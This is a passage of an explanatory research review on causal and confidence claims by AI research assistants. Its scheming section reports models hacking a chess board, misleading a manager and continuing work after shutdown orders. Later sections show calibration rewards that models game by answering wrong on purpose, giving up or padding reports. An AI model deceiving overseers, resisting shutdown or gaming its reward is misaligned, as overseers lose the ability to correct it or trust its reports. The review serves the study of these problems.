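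The score also isn't a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a 70% forecast scores 0.58 on average, while a 100% forecast scores 0.70. Li and colleagues note that bold forecasts can inflate a score and warn against using it to rank the models. They present the numbers as support for a case study, not as a benchmark.

### When the actor is a model

Researchers face the same problem when they describe AI systems. Some say that models are "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers don't want. This is a claim about intent as well as behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that much of the evidence doesn't justify the claim about intent.

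Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which excited researchers. Later, Herb Terrace analyzed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in scheming research, which they say relies on anecdotes, has too few control conditions, lacks clear theories and uses exaggerated language.

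Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, and they accept that this was hacking. But the experimenters' definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and a bad move would fit that definition too.

In other experiments, researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then give it a conflicting instruction, such as an order to shut down. If the model sometimes keeps working, it may be trying to survive, or it may just be handling contradictory instructions inconsistently. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story, such as conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

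Researchers who use the word "scheming" point to what models write before they act. In one simulation, a model that had traded on inside information wrote that it couldn't admit this, and then misled its manager. According to another team, transcripts make it "very clear that models understand that they are scheming". Some of these researchers claim less than their critics may suggest. The team behind the trading simulation said it showed only that such behavior was possible, not how common it was.

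Summerfield and colleagues agree that scheming is possible in principle, because training can reward the wrong goal and models learn from text that contains many human schemes. But they doubt that a model's written reasoning reliably shows what caused its behavior. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires.

If the model is playing a role suggested by the story, the behavior should disappear when the story changes, whereas if it has a goal of its own, the behavior should appear in many settings, including ones that don't hint at it. Until someone has run such tests, a research assistant can state with high confidence what the model did, and with less confidence why. A model that disables its own shutdown command is a safety problem under either explanation.

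### The Binance theft

Around 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Days later, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI stated that North Korea "was responsible" for the theft, without hedging or giving a confidence level (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

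The FBI also published a list of cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money. The list shows where the money went, but linking an address to a group takes further evidence. Binance said that the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went, which made the investigation harder. The company first blamed one engineer's laptop, then revised its explanation after finding other points of entry.

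Here, "who did it" covers both who stole the money and who laundered it. The FBI said that TraderTraitor was converting the stolen money into other currencies. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has tracked North Korean hackers for years, told Greig that the group usually passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers at once, so observers were probably watching the launderers. The FBI and Barnhart could both be right about the theft even if one is wrong about the laundering.

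Most of the evidence for the motive comes from outside this case. Radcliffe reports that US authorities have linked TraderTraitor to earlier thefts meant to raise money for the North Korean government. Greig quotes a former FBI official's LinkedIn post saying that the country spends stolen money on weapons. This makes money the likely motive, but it doesn't show what the money in this case was for.

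People disagreed most about the part AI had played. On 30 October, before Binance published its account of the attack, Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) reported one commentator's view that the theft signaled a wave of AI hacking. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, then said AI was making hacking easier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) turned this general remark into a claim that he blamed AI for the theft. The title of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) gives a single cause, employees letting AI write their code.

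Binance's own account, published on 3 November, describes a campaign that began in June. Hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and later stole the money through a third engineer's computer. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that on 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. He says of the other steps, "None of it required a model," which leaves open whether the attackers used one anyway. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought the launderers were more likely to have used ordinary automation with human oversight than an AI agent.

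The headline above Segal's interview says that North Korean hackers turned Binance's AI "into a weapon". A fluent assistant could merge all this into one sentence:

> North Korean hackers turned Binance's own AI into a weapon and stole $6.3 billion to fund the country's weapons program.

A version that keeps the claims separate is longer:

> Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance around 29 October 2026. The FBI says North Korea was responsible, and this is very likely. Confidence in that judgment is moderate, because outsiders can't check all of the FBI's evidence. The motive was probably to raise money for the North Korean government, judging by earlier thefts. According to the security executive Ori Segal, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools in one step of the attack. It is unclear whether the theft would have failed without it.

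The grades in the second version are judgments that another analyst might change. Someone with access to the FBI's evidence, for example, might have high confidence that North Korea was responsible.

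## How well do models tell association from causal effect?

Every claim about a causal effect depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Nobody can rerun the Binance theft without the AI tool to see whether the theft would have failed.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a three-rung ladder. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain, higher rungs need stronger evidence, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. For the mayor's leaked emails, the rungs look like this:

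| Rung | Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Did people who read the emails support the mayor less? | A survey |
| Intervention | Does showing people the emails lower their support? | An experiment that picks at random who sees them |
| Counterfactual | Would the mayor have won this election without the leak? | An experiment, plus assumptions about how this campaign would have gone |

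Suppose the emails changed nobody's vote, and a survey covers 1,000 voters who read them and 1,000 who didn't. Members of a rival party were more eager to read them, so they make up 70% of the readers and 30% of the others. If 10% of the rival party's members and 90% of everyone else vote for the mayor, the mayor gets votes from 34% of the readers and 66% of the others, a gap of 32 points even though the emails had no effect.

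An experimenter avoids this problem by sending the emails to a random half of a group of voters. Both halves then contain about the same share of rival-party members, so the half without the emails shows roughly how the other half would have voted without them. Even a clear result wouldn't settle the counterfactual question. If the emails lower support by 2 points, the answer still depends on how many people read them, how close the vote was, and what the campaign would have been about instead.

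According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), when the evidence shows only a correlation, a careful answer should admit that the evidence is insufficient, identify what prevents a causal conclusion, and suggest a study that would help. For the survey, an assistant might write that readers of the emails were more likely to belong to the rival party, so the gap can't show that the leak lost the mayor votes, but an experiment could show whether it did.

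Some benchmarks use the ladder to test a different skill. On the first rung of *METER* (2026), a model finds causal relations that a text expresses, and on the higher rungs it applies them to a changed situation. If a text explains that a procedure clears a blocked artery, the model should infer that the procedure would restore blood flow. A model could do this perfectly and still accept a causal claim that the text gives no evidence for.

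### Sorting sentences by strength

Before a model can compare a causal claim with its evidence, it has to notice that the claim is causal. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven models to sort conclusions from medical abstracts into four categories:

| Category | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Direct causal | Coffee lowers blood pressure. |
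| Conditional causal | Coffee may lower blood pressure. |
| Correlational | Coffee drinkers had lower blood pressure. |
| No relationship | The study included 200 coffee drinkers. |

Qwen-7B did best, with 32.8% correct, and the others scored between 17.5% and 25.1%. Random guessing would give 25%. Qwen-7B nevertheless assigned a probability above 95% to most of its answers. This was a token probability, not a confidence level that the model wrote out. Its average confidence can't have been higher than about 82%, given its accuracy and its expected calibration error of 0.49.

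A program that always answered "no relationship" would have outscored all seven models, because that was the correct label for about 42% of the human-labeled sentences. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' lack of a structured representation of causes. But they also trained a small classifier on the same four categories, to label newer sentences for the test, and it reached an F1 score of 0.97. Evidently a program can learn to sort these sentences without a deep grasp of causation. The poor results may have more to do with small, old models answering multiple-choice questions, and they don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

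Two patterns may matter more than the overall scores. Models did worst on conditional causal sentences, averaging 19% correct, compared with 31% on direct causal ones. A model that can't tell "may lower" from "lowers" won't detect when a summary drops the "may". Dolly-7B, a version of Pythia-7B trained further to follow instructions, was about as accurate as Pythia-7B (24.0% versus 25.1%), but its calibration error was much higher (0.36 versus 0.13).

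Models may also mistake a shared topic for a causal link. In *CLEAR-3K* (2025), models were more likely to judge that one statement explained another if the two used similar words or concepts. Larger models recognized more of the real explanations but were also more prone to this mistake. For example, a model might wrongly judge that "The leaked emails concerned a bus contract" explains "The mayor lost votes in districts with few buses" because both mention buses.

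### From paper to press release

In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) used almost the same four categories as a scale, from 0 for no relationship to 3 for direct causation. Experts had graded the main finding in 663 abstracts and in the press releases about them. A press release counts as exaggerated if its grade is higher than the abstract's, as when "may lower" (2) becomes "lowers" (3). Of the press releases, 144 (22%) exaggerated the finding, 113 (17%) understated it, and 406 matched the abstract.

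A program could either judge the two sentences together or grade each one separately and compare the grades. With the same small training set, macro-F1 was 47.4% for joint judging and 57.4% for separate grading. Training on 4,500 graded sentences raised the score for separate grading to 61.1%. Wright and Augenstein point out that separate grading had an advantage, because the correct labels also came from comparing grades. A program can also get credit despite grading both sentences wrong. If it grades an abstract 0 and a press release 1 when the true grades are 1 and 3, it is still marked correct because the press release has the higher grade in both cases.

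Pairs with one direct and one conditional causal claim were among the hardest, as they were in the later study of seven models. Newer models would probably score higher overall, but the scale is still useful. It would catch the change from "was associated with" to "lowers" in the diabetes summary from Peters and Chin-Yee's study. But it compares only wording, so if an abstract overstates the evidence, a press release that copies it counts as a match.

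### Same evidence, different question

An assistant can word its claims carefully and still apply good evidence to the wrong question. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) tests for this with 49 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe the same study and repeat the same piece of evidence word for word, but they ask different causal questions.

In one pair, researchers compare schools that received a treatment with schools that didn't. The comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the treatment. The evidence for this is that sixth-grade mathematics scores followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. That supports the comparison if the question is about sixth-grade mathematics, but not if it is about ninth-grade mathematics.

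Another pair concerns letters that remind randomly chosen households to install a smart meter. Researchers want to use the letters to estimate how meters affect electricity use, which requires that the letters affect use only through the meters. But households that couldn't install a meter also cut their use, by 4.6%, because the letters contained energy-saving tips. This finding counts against the assumption that the tips had no effect, but it is irrelevant to the worry that the letters led landlords to renovate.

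The model has to choose one of four labels:

- **Favors:** the evidence supports the condition in question.
- **Challenges:** it counts against the condition.
- **Unresolved:** it addresses the condition but doesn't settle it.
- **Wrong Target:** it bears on a different question.

In every pair, the right label is "Favors" or "Challenges" for one prompt and "Wrong Target" for the other. A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both prompts correctly, so a model whose labels depend only on whether the evidence sounds good or bad will fail. The task is clear to people. Two reviewers working separately agreed on 95 of the 98 prompts, and both chose the intended labels for 45 of the 49 pairs.

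Kong and Li recorded each model's internal state just after it read a prompt, rather than grading written answers. They trained a simple classifier on 144 other prompts to predict the label from that state. For Qwen2.5, they also looked at the scores the model gave to the four permitted answers.

| What the prediction used | Balanced accuracy | Pairs recovered, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.659 | 21 |
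| Internal state, Qwen3-8B | 0.658 | 21 |
| Internal state, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5's highest-scoring answer | 0.434 | 4 |
| Classifier on Qwen2.5's four answer scores | 0.545 | 8 |
| Classifier on words and word fragments | 0.368 | 4 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares correct for each of the three labels that occur in the test, so always giving the same label would score 0.33. For Qwen2.5, the classifier labeled 67 of the 98 prompts correctly but got both prompts right in only 21 pairs. Scoring each prompt separately would have made it look much better at matching evidence to questions.

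The gap between 21 pairs and 4 suggests that Qwen2.5's internal state contains information that its answers mostly don't reflect. Vocabulary is a less likely explanation here than in Tayebi Arasteh's study of medical evidence, because the word-based classifier recovered only 4 pairs. Comparing the internal state with the answer scores isn't quite fair, though, because the classifier for the internal state learned from 3,584 numbers and the one for the answer scores learned from four. And even if a classifier can find the information, the model may not use it when it writes.

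The number of recovered pairs also depends on the classifier's setup. When the researchers used the separate training prompts to choose one of its settings, Qwen3's total rose from 21 to 29, while the other two models' totals barely changed. All three models are small, and Qwen3 ran without its reasoning mode, so the study doesn't show how often a current research assistant would apply evidence to the wrong question in a report.

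### Paired tests for attribution and intent

Kong and Li suggest using the same design for written answers and confidence scores. No published test seems to extend it to other claim types, but that looks feasible. For the mayor's emails, the pairs might be:

| Evidence, repeated word for word | Question it addresses | Question it doesn't address |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder used a tool that only the foreign service has. | Did the service leak the emails? | If it did, was the aim to unseat the mayor? |
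| An intercepted order tells the service to "make sure the mayor loses". | Did the service want to unseat the mayor? | Did the leak change the result? |
| In an experiment, people who saw the emails supported the mayor as much as people who didn't. | Do the emails lower support for the mayor? | Who leaked them? |

A tester could ask the model for a probability on each question before and after showing it the evidence. Only the probability for the question that the evidence addresses should change.

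The first row needs the words "if it did". Suppose the tool raises the probability that the service leaked the emails from 50% to 85%, and the probability that it meant to unseat the mayor, if it did leak them, is 60%. The probability that the service leaked the emails in order to unseat the mayor then rises from 30% to 51%, even though the tool provides no evidence about motive. A tester who left out "if it did" would penalize a model for correctly reporting that rise.

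Pairs that go from intent back to attribution would also need care. The intercepted order is evidence of the service's aim, but it also makes it more likely that the service was responsible, so "Wrong Target" would be an incorrect label if the question were who did it. Developers could train and test on such pairs, provided they kept the two sets separate.

### Causal claims in fact-checking

The results of a fact-checking contest look more encouraging at first. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes six teams' systems for checking real claims that combine text with images. Each system had to find evidence and then choose a verdict, and a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found enough of the evidence that human annotators had collected.

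| System | Claims about events or properties | Causal claims | Claims with too little evidence for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| AIC CTU | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| XxP | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| REVEAL | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| fv | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Baseline | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The two best systems scored higher on causal claims than on claims about events, but only 3.4% of the 352 test claims, or about 12, were causal. HUMANE's score of 0.83 therefore means 10 correct out of 12, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 95%. Cao and colleagues warn against reading much into these figures. A system can also refute a causal claim without causal reasoning, by finding that the supposed cause never happened, and 78% of all the test claims were false.

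The last column is more worrying for a research assistant, because "not enough evidence" is often the right verdict on an effect claim. About 21 claims had too little evidence for a verdict. HUMANE classified none of them correctly and ADA-AGGR only one, though these counts are small too.

### Scoring the gap between claim and evidence

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) score how far a claim goes beyond its evidence, from 0 for a well-supported claim to 1 for a clear overstatement. A yes-or-no verdict can't express this degree. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, and had eight models find the relevant evidence in the rest of each paper. The same models then scored each claim, first from the paper alone and again with each peer review. For testing, the researchers treated the average of these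 scores as the correct answer.

Two researchers rated 30 of the claims by hand, a small sample for a dataset of this size, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the models' (Krippendorff's alpha 0.62). James and colleagues then tested how well other models predicted the average scores, using the concordance correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls if a model's scores are consistently too high or too low. The best models without special training reached 0.493. Training raised a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.323 to 0.578.

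In a case study, the researchers kept the evidence fixed and reworded one claim about how a training method moves a model's sentence representations toward a central point. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the evidence was experimental and contained no proof. A version beginning "Our observations suggest" that called the movement "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1. The stronger wording scored higher, as it should, but this is only one claim. A single number also doesn't show whether a claim is too causal, too broad or too certain.

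Joshi and colleagues use the causal ladder to make the problem more specific. Their subject is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In a pilot study, they took 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two rungs, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts:

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

For example, a researcher might train a classifier to detect from a model's internal state whether a sentence is about the past. This method shows an association, so it is on rung 1. The claim "The past tense is decodable from this layer" is also on rung 1, so the gap between method and claim is 0. The claim "The model encodes the past tense" is on rung 3 under their rules, so the gap is 2. Kong and Li used a rung-1 method, and their main conclusion, that the right label is "linearly recoverable", is also on rung 1.

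Of 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) had a gap: 76 of one rung and 23 of two. When the researchers stopped counting gaps that came only from conventional phrases, such as calling a discovered circuit "the circuit", the share fell to 47.0%. They stress that a gap shows how a reader could misunderstand a claim, not that the finding is wrong or that anybody meant to exaggerate.

The percentages depend heavily on which model grades the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with some human oversight, and the researchers then had seven models, including Opus, grade all the claims again under fixed instructions. Agreement (alpha) was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56 for the wording's, below their target of 0.6. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Opus found them in 41.9%, down from 53.5% in its original annotations. These figures measure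 agreement among models, which may share the same mistakes, and people checked only part of the work.

The main difficulty is deciding what kind of claim a verb expresses. Joshi and colleagues' annotation rules put "encodes" on rung 3, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. The rules also don't account for hedges, so "may encode" gets the same rung as "encodes". That suits a study of what a hurried reader might take away from an abstract, but if used to check a research assistant, the rules would not distinguish a report that keeps a "may" from one that drops it.

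## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to state the right confidence?

A checker can flag an overstated claim only after a model has written it, so developers would rather train the model to state the right confidence from the start. Reinforcement learning could do this, but the reward usually depends only on whether an answer is right, and models trained that way tend to become overconfident.

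### Why ordinary training teaches overconfidence

Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this kind of grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nature published a version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

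Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search for a culprit's motive finds nothing conclusive, a guess still has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

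Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and at 0.9 it costs 9.

This argument explains why models guess, but not why they sound certain when guessing. A grader that checks only the answer gives "probably group X" and "certainly group X" the same score. Mehul Damani, a doctoral student at MIT, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that standard training "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

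*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained only to be right was correct 63% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC.

Human raters may add to the problem. Developers often train assistants to produce answers that people prefer, so if raters choose the more confident of two answers, the model is penalized even for accurate hedges. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that such training "rewards confident responses regardless of correctness". This describes the outcome of training without isolating raters' preferences.

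Some evidence points the other way. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and others, in which models trained on human preferences stated confidence levels that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. In the survey *Generics in science communication*, people disliked the sweeping sentences that ChatGPT-5 preferred, so a model used as a rater might encourage overstatement more than people do. A direct test would have raters score the same answer with and without a justified hedge.

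### A reward for the right number

Damani and colleagues have the model write a confidence q after its answer. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

The squared term is the Brier score for one answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

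The last expression is highest, at p², when q equals p. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' exam, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Suppose the model takes the exam at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and answers whenever t is below its confidence q. If each exam has a weight of 2(1 − t), the totals are

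right: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are the two rewards above.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It adds ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, both of which are negative. Combined with 1 point for being right, it gives an honest model an expected reward of

p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, the expected reward is −0.07. If the model instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states almost no confidence in it, it loses almost nothing. It therefore does better by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

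Under the logarithmic score, a right answer at very low confidence earns less than a wrong one. No fixed bonus for being right can prevent this, because ln(q) falls without limit as the stated confidence q approaches 0. Damani and colleagues' rule avoids the problem because a right answer always earns 2q more than a wrong answer with the same confidence. Developers can also make the logarithmic score safe by giving it a small weight and not allowing confidences very close to 0 or 1.

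### How well it works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

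| Training | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, ECE | Other tasks, correct | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other tasks, it more than halved the error that ordinary training left, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. A reader who took the stated confidences literally would be off by about 21 percentage points on average.

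Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

In a similar experiment on mathematics, the calibration reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell slightly, from 72.9% to 72.7%. First training the model to imitate 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration further. But it cut accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because it erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

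The trained model also gave incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question on different attempts, with confidence levels that often added up to more than 100%. For example, in one attempt at a report, it might state 70% confidence that group X attacked a plant, and in another, 60% confidence that group Y attacked it alone.

### One score for each sentence

A research report needs many confidence levels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model also scores each sentence from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. After dividing both by 10, let cᵢ be the confidence and fᵢ the factuality of sentence i. For n sentences, the main reward is

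r = λ × (1/n) × Σ [1 + (fᵢ × ln(cᵢ) + (1 − fᵢ) × ln(1 − cᵢ)) / Rmax]

where λ and Rmax set the scale. This is a logarithmic score averaged over the sentences. The researchers added smaller rewards for informativeness and correct formatting.

They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on descriptions of people, places and things from WildHallucinations, a collection of 7,919 subjects that came up in real conversations with chatbots. They tested the models on held-out subjects and on two other datasets, Bios and PopQA. With Llama, the results on biographies were:

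| Method | Brier score × 100 | Calibration error × 100 | Rank correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 20.9 | 24.1 | 1.2 |
| LUQ, which compares repeated answers | 20.0 | 29.5 | 63.8 |
| Imitating examples with correct scores | 16.6 | 26.1 | 58.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 10.1 | 11.1 | 68.7 |
| Learning from pairs of good and bad scores | 9.2 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

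The model had never trained on this dataset, so some of what it had learned carried over to similar texts. It was also about 20 times as fast as LUQ, because it wrote its scores along with the text. On WildHallucinations, though, the untrained model had a lower calibration error (6.0) than the model trained with reinforcement learning (8.2), but the untrained model's scores were nearly useless for telling true sentences from false ones. Their rank correlation was 9.1, compared with 63.1 after training.

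The main reward contains no bonus for being right, so a false sentence with a confidence score of 0 can earn as much as a true one with a score of 10. Zhang and colleagues report that their models kept writing answers of similar length and accuracy. The informativeness reward, and a penalty for drifting far from the original model, may have prevented worse behavior.

A single score per sentence also combines separate claims. Suppose the model writes, "A foreign service leaked the emails to unseat the mayor," and the checker finds the culprit right but the motive wrong. If the checker scores the sentence 5 out of 10, the model gets the highest reward by stating a confidence of 5, but a reader can't tell from that number which half to doubt. Zhang and colleagues chose sentences over smaller claims because sentences are easier to read and need no separate splitting step.

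### Padding and omission

Scoring each claim separately would remove that ambiguity, but the model also chooses which claims to make. Take the figures from the story of the mayor's emails, and suppose that a judge can score all four claims separately and that the model states each probability honestly. Its expected scores are:

| Claim | Probability p | Damani's reward, p² | Squared-error penalty alone, −p(1 − p) |
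|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Attribution | 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Intent | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Effect | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Total | | 2.13 | −0.60 |

If the developer adds up the rewards in the third column, the model can raise its total by padding the report. Ten more facts that are each 98% certain, such as the date of the election and the mayor's name, would add 9.6 points. One such fact earns over ten times as much as an honest estimate of the leak's effect. In a report with a word limit, the model would score higher by replacing the effect claim with another date.

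If the penalty is the only reward, the model can raise its score by omitting claims. Dropping the intent and effect claims improves its total from −0.60 to −0.15, and an empty report scores 0, the highest possible total. But the reader would lose the two claims that probably prompted the question.

Averaging over all claims doesn't solve this. The average of the four values of p² is 0.53. It rises to 0.68 if the model drops the effect claim, and to 0.84 if it keeps all four claims and adds ten safe facts.

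The score also depends on how a claim is worded. "The leak did not decide the election" has a probability of 0.70, so it would earn 0.49 instead of 0.09, although it conveys the same estimate as a 0.30 probability that the leak did decide it. A developer who wants to compare reports fairly would have to decide in advance which wording of each claim to score.

One possible remedy is to give intent and effect claims more weight. The effect claim would need a weight of almost 11 to be worth as much as a safe fact, but the model could then pad its report with speculative effect claims. The weight should multiply the whole reward, because increasing only the penalty can make it worthwhile for the model to be wrong on purpose.

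Another remedy is to average within each claim type and then across the four types. Adding ten safe occurrence claims would then leave the score at 0.53. The developer would also have to penalize omitting the effect claim. With the squared-error penalty, each missing type could add 0.25, the same penalty a 50% guess always receives. An honest claim with confidence p would never do worse on average, because its expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The model could still add easy claims within a type, and it would be penalized for omitting a motive even when an event has none to report. A fixed list of questions for each event would prevent most padding.

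No published training run seems to have tested weights or averages by claim type. In the closest experiment, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list a fixed number of answers, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences. For questions with only one right answer, the confidences must add up to no more than 1.

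On medical cases, the model had to name three possible diagnoses with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis at 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each. It found more correct diagnoses per case (0.77 versus 0.65) than a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times. But its top choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. A research assistant could list possible answers in the same way, though this experiment suggests that its first choice might become less accurate.

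### What happens when the reward is wrong

Tan and colleagues tested whether models really exploit badly designed rewards. They trained three small models on mathematics and HotpotQA questions with different combinations of correctness and calibration rewards. With Qwen2.5-3B, the shares of right answers were:

| Reward | HotpotQA with missing evidence: easy | medium | hard | Original HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
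| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Squared-error penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and squared error (Damani's reward) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and double squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

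With the penalty alone, the model learned to give wrong answers and mark them as wrong. Doubling the squared error meant that giving up scored better than trying on any question the model had less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Sometimes the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Developers might miss the problem because, as the last column shows, all the rewards except the pure penalty produced similar accuracy on the original HotpotQA, where the evidence was complete. A reward that seems safe on well-documented events could still teach a model to give up on questions about motives and effects. *UCPO* also treats reward hacking as a problem with uncertainty-based rewards, and adjusts the weight of those rewards during training according to how hard a question is.

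Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that are still highest when the model states the true probability, but some penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. A developer who considers a false accusation worse than an overly cautious one could choose the first kind for attribution claims. However, one of the rewards that most favored caution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easier questions in a difficult mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

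### Confidence in a research agent

In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia several times before giving a short answer. The agents state a confidence after each search and another after the answer. Before any calibration training, the confidence stated after the last search was better calibrated than the one stated after the answer. For one model, the expected calibration error was 0.39 after the last search and 0.52 after the answer. This suggests asking a research-assistant model to grade its evidence before it drafts a conclusion.

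DualStake rewards both numbers with a bet. Let a be the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, measured by how well its words match the correct answer. For a confidence c, the reward is

(2a − 1) × c

where any c below 0.1 counts as 0.1 and any c above 0.9 counts as 0.9. The agent also gets a separate reward for the answer itself. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the results were:

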